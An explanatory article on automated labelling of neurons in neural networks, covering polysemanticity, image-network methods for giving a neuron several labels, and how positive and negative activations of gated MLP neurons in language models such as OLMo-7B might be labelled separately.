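# Multiple labels for polysemantic neurons, including separate labels for positive and negative activations

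## Neurons, their labels and why one label may not be enough

A neuron label is a short, plain-language description of what one neuron in a neural network responds to, such as "days of the week" or "legal clauses". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use large language models to write these labels because a network can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand. Most tools give each neuron one label. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some newer tools give a neuron more than one label, such as one for its positive outputs and another for its negative outputs, or one for each group of texts it responds to.

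### Neurons, activations and exemplars

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token's list on its own. The neurons are the units of the MLP. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the MLP's work at one token essentially as

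$$h' = f(h W_1)\,W_2$$

where *h* is the incoming list, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights that training has fixed, and *f* is a nonlinear function. Each neuron has one column of *W*₁. It multiplies every number in *h* by the matching weight in that column and adds up the products, which gives its pre-activation. The function *f* turns the pre-activation into the activation, a single number at each token. The neuron also has a row of output weights in *W*₂, and its activation sets how strongly that row enters the layer's output.

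Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This common convention ignores negative activations. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the model over a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep a few texts as exemplars, usually those with the highest activations. This is sensible because most neurons are barely active most of the time, but the exemplars show only one extreme of the neuron's behavior.

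### The single-label method

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they used GPT-4 to label every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Their method, which most later work builds on, has three steps.

The first step is to write the label. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the 20 with the highest activations. GPT-4, the explainer, received exemplars with the activation at each token and wrote a short description of the pattern. The team also tried random texts, but top exemplars worked better.

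Next, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. Given the label and a text, but not the real activations, it predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The predictions are whole numbers from 0 to 10, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes. Because the scale starts at zero, it can't distinguish a negative activation from no activation.

The last step compares the predictions with the real activations. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two, over all tokens *t* in the test texts:

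$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here *a* is the real activation, *â* is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relation between them. Doubling all the predictions or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, so the simulator only has to predict the pattern of activations, not their scale or offset.

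The scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average over GPT-2 XL's neurons as 0.15 and adds that it falls with depth. OpenAI counted "over 1,000" labels with a score of at least 0.8, out of 307,200, and said that the vast majority scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 of the neurons from the released data and found a mean of 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating texts first, and a rule that used only this order, without reading any label, scored 0.227. Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat, but 0.16 still seems weak evidence that the typical label is right.

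The labels fall short partly because of the language models, since GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. The neurons may also be part of the reason. OpenAI lists as a limitation that a neuron may represent many distinct concepts, too many for a short description. In the original work, Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that a label could predict well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, as Atkinson and Feucht report, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The gap supports the idea that single neurons are the wrong unit to label, but less strongly than its size suggests, because the search adjusted the directions to raise the same score used in the comparison.

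### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The idea came from research on image networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and credits Olah and colleagues with popularizing it in 2017. One of their examples was a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

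Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons' responses. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in French") than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Feldhus and Kopf, like many other authors, present polysemanticity simply as a consequence of superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features are each either present (1) or absent (0), and one unit stores their difference, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive value means that only the first feature is present, a negative value means that only the second is, and zero means that both or neither are. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of texts, both occur together in only 0.25%. Using the positive part of *h* to estimate the first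 feature and the negative part to estimate the second then recovers about 95% of the variance of each. The sign separates the two features almost perfectly in this toy model, which makes it the best case for labelling positive and negative activations separately. A trained network may not separate two features this cleanly.

According to the same survey, polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. For example, two neurons are enough to represent two features, with one feature on each neuron. If this arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron's activation becomes proportional to *f*₁ + *f*₂ and the other's to *f*₁ − *f*₂. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers them without loss.

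Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, showed that random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and that training can leave them there even when each feature could have had its own neuron. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) adds another cause, which is that models split words into tokens. The same word fragment appears in unrelated words, so a neuron that responds to the fragment responds to all of them. Similarly, a neuron that responds to "bank" will appear to mix rivers with finance, although it may only be tracking the word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition wrongly count such cases as superposition. Finally, a neuron may track a single concept that people have no word for, and so only appear to mix several.

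Shi and colleagues say that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone. The cause affects how many labels a neuron needs. Two labels could in principle completely describe a neuron that mixes two rotated features, but no short list will completely describe one that takes a small part in hundreds of features. A neuron that tracks a word form may need only one label, the word itself.

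### How a single label fails

A neuron might have an activation of 10 on words for chess openings, 10 on words for tax forms, and 0 on everything else. If its top exemplars happened to be mostly about chess, the explainer would label it "chess openings", which is correct but covers only half of what the neuron responds to. If the exemplars included both kinds and the explainer had to produce one phrase, it might give "specialist vocabulary", which covers both meanings but also medicine, sailing and many other subjects.

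Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 100 test tokens, 10 about chess openings and 10 about tax forms. A simulator that follows the label "chess openings" perfectly scores 0.67. A simulator that follows "specialist vocabulary" and predicts activity on 60 tokens, including the correct 20, scores 0.41. If the test texts contain no tax forms, "chess openings" scores a perfect 1, and a user could not tell from that score that the neuron has a second meaning.

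A label can be too broad or too narrow even when a neuron or feature has just one specific meaning. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error on OpenAI's best labels. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to produce words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on these words and phrases 64% of the time. The team also searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron was active, and the labels covered 50% of it. One neuron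 labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not to "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

### The same neuron in different corpora

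The explainer can only describe what the exemplars contain, and the exemplars depend on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can make a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, appear to encode one simple concept when it in fact encodes something far more complex. BERT is an early language model from Google, and the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of its final layer's output, not the MLP units described above. Chen summarizes the lesson as being that the explanation a neuron gets depends on the data used to find its top activations.

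They attributed this partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations. Sentences with nearby representations tend to be alike, so the sentences furthest along a given direction will probably have something in common. Random directions, which nobody has reason to think the model uses, gave coherent patterns about as often as neurons did.

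This is a good argument against trusting one label from one corpus. But several neat labels are also poor evidence that a neuron really has those meanings, because a tool that sorts exemplars into groups and labels each group would probably produce a handful of neat labels for a random direction too.

### Dividing a neuron before labelling it

Tools that write several labels for a neuron first divide its behaviour into parts, and they have done this in four ways. Some divide by polarity, collecting the most positive and the most negative exemplars separately and labelling each set. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) clusters exemplars that resemble each other and labels every cluster. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* divides the activation scale into intervals, on the theory that moderate activations may represent one concept and high activations another. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights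 in Vocabulary Space* (2026) divides the neuron's weights, which requires no exemplars. Its method, ROTATE, breaks the weights into vocabulary channels, which are directions that each point to a small set of related tokens.

Whether any of these recovers the meanings that a neuron mixes depends on four things. First, each label has to be true, meaning that text that fits it should activate the neuron in the way the label implies. Huang and colleagues measured this at 64%. A simulation score can easily miss a false label. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored labels on five top-activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

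The labels together also have to cover all of the neuron's behaviour, including its response to text from corpora that supplied no exemplars and its activations well below the maximum. They have to be distinct, since "contracts", "court rulings" and "legal language" may be one meaning under three names. Meeting both requirements is harder because the number of labels is often a setting of the tool. ROTATE, for instance, runs 50 rounds on every neuron without estimating how many meanings the neuron has.

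Using more than one label also requires a way to tell which one applies to a new text. If one label describes positive activations and the other negative ones, anyone who has run the model on the text can choose between them by checking the activation's sign. Someone who has only the text and the two labels must infer the sign from the wording, and if both labels seem to fit, or neither does, the labels give no prediction.

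## Tests on image networks, where the concepts are known

Researchers gave image neurons several labels before they tried the same with language models. Images were easier to work with because people had already marked which concepts appear in them and where. For example, Broden, a widely used dataset that Bau and colleagues released in 2017, labels individual pixels with concepts such as "dog" or "sky". A program can compare these marked regions with the regions that activate a neuron, so no language model has to predict the activations from a label.

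### Measuring the overlap

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each location, and researchers treat the filter as one neuron. Network Dissection, the method that Bau and colleagues built on Broden, takes the locations with the highest 0.5% of a neuron's activations and finds the concept whose marked pixels overlap them best. It measures the overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

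$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap S(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup S(x)|}$$

For each image *x*, *M*(*x*) is the set of pixels where the neuron's activation falls in the chosen range, and *S*(*x*) is the set of pixels marked with the concept. The score is 1 when the two sets match perfectly.

Suppose a neuron's highest activations cover 400 cat pixels, 400 dog pixels and 200 other pixels, in a dataset with 1,000 cat pixels and 1,000 dog pixels in total. The label "cat" has an intersection of 400 and a union of 1,600, which gives an IoU of 0.25, and "dog" scores the same. The combined label "cat OR dog" has an intersection of 800 and a union of 2,200, so it scores 0.36. Real scores are much lower. Network Dissection accepts a label with an IoU above 0.04, according to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024).

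Mu and Andreas introduced combined labels of this kind in 2020. Their search starts from the best single concepts, joins each to other concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT, keeps the few best formulas and repeats. It usually stops at three concepts. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested single concepts and formulas on the last layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier. The average IoU was 0.05 for single concepts and 0.08 for formulas, most of which used OR.

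A neuron that responds to pets in general would be labeled "cat OR dog" if nobody had marked "pet" in the dataset, so the label doesn't necessarily show that the neuron has two meanings. Longer formulas also tend to score higher regardless of what the neuron does. Suppose that 100 of the 200 other pixels in the example fall on sofas, because pets sit on them, and that the dataset has 150 sofa pixels in all. "Cat OR dog OR sofa" then scores 0.40. Adding a concept that doesn't overlap the others raises the IoU whenever the neuron's active region covers more than IoU/(1 + IoU) of that concept's pixels, where IoU is the current score. At an IoU of 0.05, this threshold is only about 5%.

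### A label for each range of activation

Both methods use only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead sorted all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each cluster. A neuron therefore gets up to 15 concepts. They used five clusters because adding more mostly repeated the same labels. They also found a way to cut the search time from over an hour per neuron to under two minutes.

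The average IoU rose from 0.08 to 0.15, but nearly all of the increase came from the weak activations. The cluster of lowest activations averaged 0.27, and the cluster of highest activations averaged 0.09. Many of the labels for the lowest cluster were lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey".

To find out what these colour labels meant, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Every cluster got labels of this kind. The researchers called these default labels, meaning labels the search returns when activations are unrelated to the image's content. In the trained ResNet18, 93% of the lowest clusters had default labels, as did 37% of the second-lowest. The share fell to 1% in the middle cluster and zero in the top two.

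This control is especially useful because the scores alone would have been misleading. The cluster of lowest activations scored better than the cluster of highest activations on all six of the study's measures of label quality, including IoU. Default labels score well because colours and weak activations are both widespread. The control gives good reason to think that the upper clusters' labels reflect something the network learned, although it can't show that each label is a separate meaning.

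The same test gives an early hint about negative activations. ResNet18 applies ReLU, a function that turns every negative value into zero, so its lowest cluster lies just above zero. La Rosa and colleagues also tested a layer of another network, DenseNet161, that has no ReLU and can output negative values. In that layer, default labels made up 95% of the labels in the middle cluster, near zero, but only 5% in both the highest cluster and the lowest, which holds the most negative activations. At least in this layer, strongly negative activations seem to be about as specific as strongly positive ones, so a method that discards them loses information.

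Different labels at different activation ranges don't necessarily indicate different meanings. In the ReLU networks, labels often became more specific as activations rose. One neuron, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also tended to fall on the area around the object that caused the stronger ones, so a label for a middle range may describe an object's surroundings. Other neurons are harder to explain this way. One had labels that included windmill, closet and amusement park at different ranges.

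La Rosa and colleagues read the labels of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged about 85% of them polysemantic. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had put the share at 31%. Some of this increase is almost automatic, since a neuron with five formulas has more chances to show an unrelated pair of concepts. If each formula had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of neurons would have at least one that did. A neuron's ranges aren't independent, and many of the lowest ones have only a default label, so the close match is partly luck. Still, I would not take 85% as an estimate of how many neurons mix meanings, and La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective.

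### How much the top activations matter

A label for weak activations is useful only if those activations affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, by setting one neuron's activation to zero at a time and recording how the network's accuracy and loss (its prediction error) changed on each test image. They then added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most.

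The top 0.2% of images, about 100 pictures, accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, over seven times their proportional share. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating images matter more than others, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. MILAN, a labelling model trained on human descriptions of neurons, uses 15 images per neuron, which account for about 0.26% of the total effect.

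These figures probably understate the top images' share of the effect somewhat. The calculation ignores whether a change helped or hurt, so small changes that would cancel out over many images add up instead. Zero is also not a typical value for many neurons, so setting them to zero disturbs the network even on images where they were at their usual level. But these problems would have to be very large for the top images to account for most of the effect instead of 1.5%.

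Oikarinen and Weng therefore proposed a label that covers the whole scale at once, a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here *P*(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that concept *c*ᵢ is present in image *x*, and *w*ᵢ is the concept's weight. The label "3 × dog + 2 × cat" predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. The probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image. The method first fits weights for the full list of concepts while pushing most of them towards zero. It then builds a short label by adding one concept at a time, and stops at ten concepts or when another would improve the prediction too little.

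A weighted sum gives a prediction from the image alone, but someone using labels for separate ranges must first run the network to find out which label applies. Oikarinen and Weng also object that 15 concepts in five formulas are hard to understand. The number of labels in their own method again depends on a setting, because the user decides how much improvement justifies another concept.

In one of their examples, a neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top-activating images miss the animals. Another neuron responds to birds across its whole activation range, with different kinds of bird at different levels. The researchers count it as mostly monosemantic even though its label lists several concepts.

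On held-out images, the version with SigLIP reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that picks one concept from a list, reached 0.19. The researchers also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the network's performance remained, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average. Linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times the best earlier method. At that score, even a label with several concepts leaves out almost everything the neuron contributes.

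### Sorting the top images into groups

The other way to find several meanings is to sort a neuron's top images. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated a neuron in Inception V3, another image classifier. They described each image by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer and grouped images with similar activations. The average of each group gives a direction in the layer, which they call a concept vector. A person still has to name each direction and its group of images.

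For one neuron, the groups were peacocks and vans, and for another they were rolls of toilet paper and the faces of one breed of dog. The grouping uses the rest of the layer, so the layer as a whole can distinguish peacocks from vans even though the first neuron can't. A later layer could therefore use the other neurons to determine which meaning applies.

The number of groups depends on a distance threshold, which the user chooses. At the study's threshold of 15, a neuron that responds to apples and sports fields has three groups, because three images of nets form their own. The method discards the nets because it drops any group with fewer than five images. At thresholds from about 16 to 28, the neuron has only two groups. Another neuron responds to underwater scenes. At 15, it has one group for scuba divers and one for scenes such as coral, but these merge above about 17. A threshold of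 20 would separate apples from sports and keep the underwater scenes together. Most people would probably want that result, but it would be hard to know to choose 20 before looking at the images. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* later applied clustering to the texts that activate neurons in language models.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the groups on eight people, three of them experts. The participants saw images from one group with an intruder from another, and they found the intruder every time. They also agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test was small, but it shows that the groups look coherent to people. The groups may still miss some of the neuron's behaviour. For the apples-and-sports neuron, the method removed outliers and small groups, which left only 52 of the top 100 images, and the analysis included no images below the top 100.

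Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues' method, produces text directly. One model captions a neuron's top images, and GPT-3.5 summarizes what most of the captions have in common as five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the method normally keeps the candidate whose pictures score best, mainly on how strongly they activate the neuron. The multi-label variant keeps several of the top candidates, but if two have a similarity above 0.81 according to CLIP, a model that compares texts and images, it drops the lower-ranked one.

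I doubt that this variant does much to separate unrelated meanings. The summary is meant to capture what most captions share, so it can lose a meaning that appears in a minority of images before any candidate labels are generated. The published examples fit this concern. One neuron's labels mention polka dots, metal textures and that both are mainly black and white. These seem more like aspects of the same images than unrelated meanings. Bai and colleagues also describe a failure case in which a neuron they consider uninterpretable or polysemantic got the vague label "patterned items".

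The cut-off of 0.81 would also often keep two people's descriptions of the same neuron as separate meanings, since such descriptions had an average similarity of 0.79 in the same paper. The people may sometimes have noticed different things, but similarity in wording is clearly a poor guide to whether a neuron has one meaning or two. Bai and colleagues illustrate the variant with examples but give no scores for it.

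### Neurons with planted meanings

In all of these tests, nobody knows the neuron's true list of meanings. One solution is to build artificial neurons whose meanings the researchers choose. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built 85 of them in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) to test MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V runs its own experiments on a neuron. MAIA can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones and check how the activation changes.

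Each artificial neuron is an object detector for concepts the researchers specify, and its activation is the detector's confidence. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. The rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two candidate labels better matched the true description. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time. On the quarter of the neurons that human experts also labelled, the judges preferred MAIA's label to the expert's 53% of the time.

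These percentages combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both halves of an "A or B" neuron. They also measure preference rather than correctness. If the correct label is "trains or instruments", a judge will prefer "trains" to "shiny objects", even though "trains" misses half of the neuron. The share of two-concept neurons whose label named both concepts and added nothing false would be more informative.

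A second test in the study comes closer to this. The labels from MAIA, MILAN and an expert are each used to write seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. For each label, GPT-4 then picks the prompts that fit it best and worst from the combined pool of 42. The published version of *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* gives the example of a neuron that responds to trains or dogs. If its label is "trains", GPT-4 might pick a dog prompt as one that should have no effect. The neuron would respond strongly to the resulting image, which would show that the label leaves out dogs. But this works only if one of the other labels led to a prompt about dogs. On this test, MAIA's labels for the artificial neurons did better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'.

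Even a perfect result on this test would not show that the method works on real neurons. A detector with two target concepts can be equally confident about both, so both have a good chance of appearing among the top images. The snow neuron described above is harder to label because its second meaning appears only at lower activations. A planted test on text is even less informative about multiple labels, because each artificial unit had only one planted description. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which recovered 88% of the descriptions in that test.

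### The 2025 comparison

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same neurons. Earlier studies had usually asked people whether a label fitted the images that activated a neuron most, so a label could score well without accounting for the neuron's response to other images. This study estimated the correlation between a concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. Having people rate every image would have cost about $600,000 for the study's 1,000 labels. The researchers instead had people rate only the most informative images and combined the ratings statistically, which cost $720. They estimate that reaching the same accuracy with randomly chosen images and simpler ways of combining the ratings would have cost $108,000.

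The raters saw only single-concept labels, because a combined label requires separate ratings for each concept. The test covered 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, an image network with MLP neurons like those of a language model. Linear explanations, limited to one concept, had the highest average correlation at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both scored about 0.12, perhaps because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most and write labels that are too specific.

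Labels with several concepts were tested only in an automated screening round, in which SigLIP judged whether each concept was present. The round also included INVERT, which joins the dataset's class names with logical operators. The table shows the average correlations from that round, along with those for the matching single-concept version where one exists.

| Method | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, several | Vision transformer, one concept | Vision transformer, several |
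|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, extended to logical formulas | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Clustered, one concept per range (5 in all) | – | 0.10 | – | 0.05 |
| Clustered, three concepts per range (15 in all) | – | 0.15 | – | 0.06 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Linear, dataset labels | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

More concepts usually helped, but the way a method combined them mattered more than their number. Linear explanations with SigLIP gained the most in ResNet-50, where they averaged fewer than five concepts per neuron, compared with fewer than two in the vision transformer. The clustered method with 15 concepts did worse in ResNet-50 than several single-concept methods, and its five-concept version scored below Network Dissection's single label. Its default colour labels for weak activations may be part of the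 reason, since they give almost no information about which images activate the neuron.

However, the comparison somewhat favoured linear explanations, a method two of the researchers had developed. That method fits its weights to predict activations, which is very close to what the correlation measures, whereas the clustered method selects its formulas for overlap. The clustered method also relied on Broden, which Oikarinen and colleagues point out lacks many of the animal species that neurons in these networks respond to. It is also designed for a grid of activations, but the vision transformer's neurons each give a single number. The low scores are therefore better evidence against this set of concepts and way of combining them than against labelling each range separately.

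## What positive and negative activations do in a language model

La Rosa and colleagues found that strongly negative activations were about as specific as strongly positive ones in the one image layer where they could compare the two. Neurons in most recent language models can also output both positive and negative activations, so one database of labels for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has a separate label for each polarity. Whether separate labels make sense depends on how a neuron produces a negative activation and how that activation affects the model's output.

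### How a gated neuron gets its sign

Most recent open models, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families, use gated MLPs. A neuron in a gated MLP has two sets of input weights instead of one, so it computes two weighted sums of its input, the gate reading *g* and the input reading *u*. Its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

SiLU, also known as Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. In between, it dips slightly below zero. Its lowest value is about −0.28, at *t* = −1.28, and by *t* = −5 it has risen back to −0.03. A gate is open if its reading is positive and closed otherwise. The two readings can have four combinations of signs:

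| Gate reading | Input reading | SiLU(gate reading) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1.28 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| −1.28 | −2 | −0.28 | 0.56 |

The activation has the same sign as the input reading when the gate is open, but the opposite sign and a much smaller magnitude when the gate is closed. A closed gate could produce an activation of 5.7 only if the input reading were about −20 or lower. The most extreme activations, which tools use to choose exemplars, therefore usually come from open gates and have the same sign as the input reading.

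As a result, a neuron's most positive and most negative exemplars usually share whatever opened the gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a hypothetical example in which the gate weights detect that a verb should come next and the input weights detect the word "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron's activation would be positive if the model is leaning towards "review" and negative if it is leaning away from it. Two labels for this neuron would describe opposite cases of one condition. But other neurons may well have unrelated meanings at the two ends, because a text can give a strongly negative input reading for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes the reading positive.

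The polarity split matters less in older models such as GPT-2. Each neuron has one reading, which passes through GELU, a function with a similar shape to SiLU and a minimum of about −0.17. A reading of 3 gives an activation of 3.0, but a reading of −3 gives only −0.004, and the lowest activations come from readings near −0.75. A tool that collected a GPT-2 neuron's most negative activations would find texts with mildly negative readings and miss those with the most negative ones. OpenAI therefore lost little information by scoring GPT-2 XL's neurons on a scale from 0 to 10, but the same scale would lose much more in a gated model.

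*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron that shows the difference between pre-activations and activations. The neuron has a single reading and uses GELU, in a model where most weights are zero. Its highest pre-activations, between 3.5 and 3.9, are on speech verbs such as "whispered". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are". GELU leaves the high values almost unchanged but turns the low ones into almost zero. The neuron's average pre-activation is −2.0, which gives an activation of about −0.05. "Is and are" is a reasonable label for the lowest pre-activations, but the rest of the network receives nearly the same value on these words as on an ordinary word.

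### What a negative activation does to the output

The layer multiplies the neuron's output weights by its activation and adds the result to the token's list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token that could come next. The sign of the activation therefore determines which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Suppose each unit of activation raises the score of "when" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "there" by 0.2. An activation of 4 then raises "when" by 2 and lowers "there" by 0.8, while an activation of −4 lowers "when" by 2 and raises "there" by 0.8.

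This describes only the direct effect on the scores. Later layers also read the list and can respond to what the neuron added. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) found that most neurons in the GELU models trained for the study acted through later layers, and that the few with a visible effect on next-token scores were mostly near the end of the network. A label such as "promotes *when*" is therefore most useful for late neurons.

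Neuron 10972 in layer 30 of 32 in OLMo-7B is one of these. Gerstner and Schütze found that its output weights point away from "when", so a negative activation promotes the word. From its weights, they infer that the gate opens if "when" is not yet a likely prediction. The input reading is then negative if the text concerns time, so the neuron promotes "when", and positive otherwise, so the neuron suppresses the word further. In their sample of 20 million tokens, the strongest negative activation was −6.14 and the strongest positive one was 2.67. A tool that kept only positive exemplars would therefore miss this neuron's negative activations, including its strongest.

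Many of the negative exemplars end in "at" where a normal sentence would continue with "once". In the strongest exemplar, the next words are "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program paraphrased these texts and replaced "once" with words that mean the same in other contexts. If so, a label based on the exemplars might be "*at* in badly paraphrased web text", while one based on the neuron's output would be "promotes *when*". Both could be correct, so even one polarity can have two useful labels.

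Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in detail. In four of them, the strongest positive activation was five to six times the size of the strongest negative one. They report that the stronger side was often easier to interpret. The researchers chose neurons in late layers whose output weights clearly favoured or opposed a few tokens, so the six are not a random sample. Even so, a tool that always writes two labels will probably sometimes label a side that has no clear pattern.

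Which side counts as positive is also partly a convention. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's input weights and its output weights flips the sign of its activation but leaves its contribution to the layer's output unchanged. The model behaves exactly as before, but the neuron's positive and negative labels swap. An average score for "positive labels" across many neurons therefore means little unless researchers first fix the signs by some rule. The swap makes no difference to a tool that labels both sides, but a tool that labels only positive activations will now describe the activations that were previously negative.

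Something like this seems to have happened with neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B. In Gerstner and Schütze (2025), a text with "door" followed by "often" gave the neuron's strongest negative activation. In *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), the same pair of words appears with the neuron's strongest positive activations. The weights described in the two papers also differ by exactly this change of sign.

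Once the signs are fixed, they carry information. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) recorded only the sign of each gated neuron's activation on single vocabulary tokens and compared these signs with 175 concepts. Some neurons' signs correlated with particular concepts, but the study did not test whether the model uses the signs.

### How often each combination occurs

GLUScope shows separate exemplars for all four sign combinations of a neuron's gate and input readings, with 16 texts for each. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and released counts of the combinations for every neuron. Across the model, they found a strong negative correlation between a property of a neuron's weights and how often its readings have particular signs. They looked closely at the exemplars of only one neuron, 9634, whose output weights point towards "again" under the signs used in GLUScope.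 Its gate and input weights both point away from "again" and resemble each other, so the researchers expected the two readings to have the same sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive. The activation was often negative, so the weights alone predicted the neuron's polarity poorly.

Of the neuron's four groups of exemplars, the researchers found no clear pattern in the two with a positive input reading, whether the gate was open or closed. When the gate was open and the input reading was negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When the gate and input readings were both negative, the strongest activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for example after "once". The two negative numbers multiply to a small positive activation, so the neuron slightly promotes "again" in these texts.

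A tool that labelled this neuron's most positive and most negative exemplars would miss the "again" pattern, because the pattern's positive activations are much smaller than those from open gates, which show no pattern. To find it, the tool would have to group exemplars by both readings, not just by the sign of the activation.

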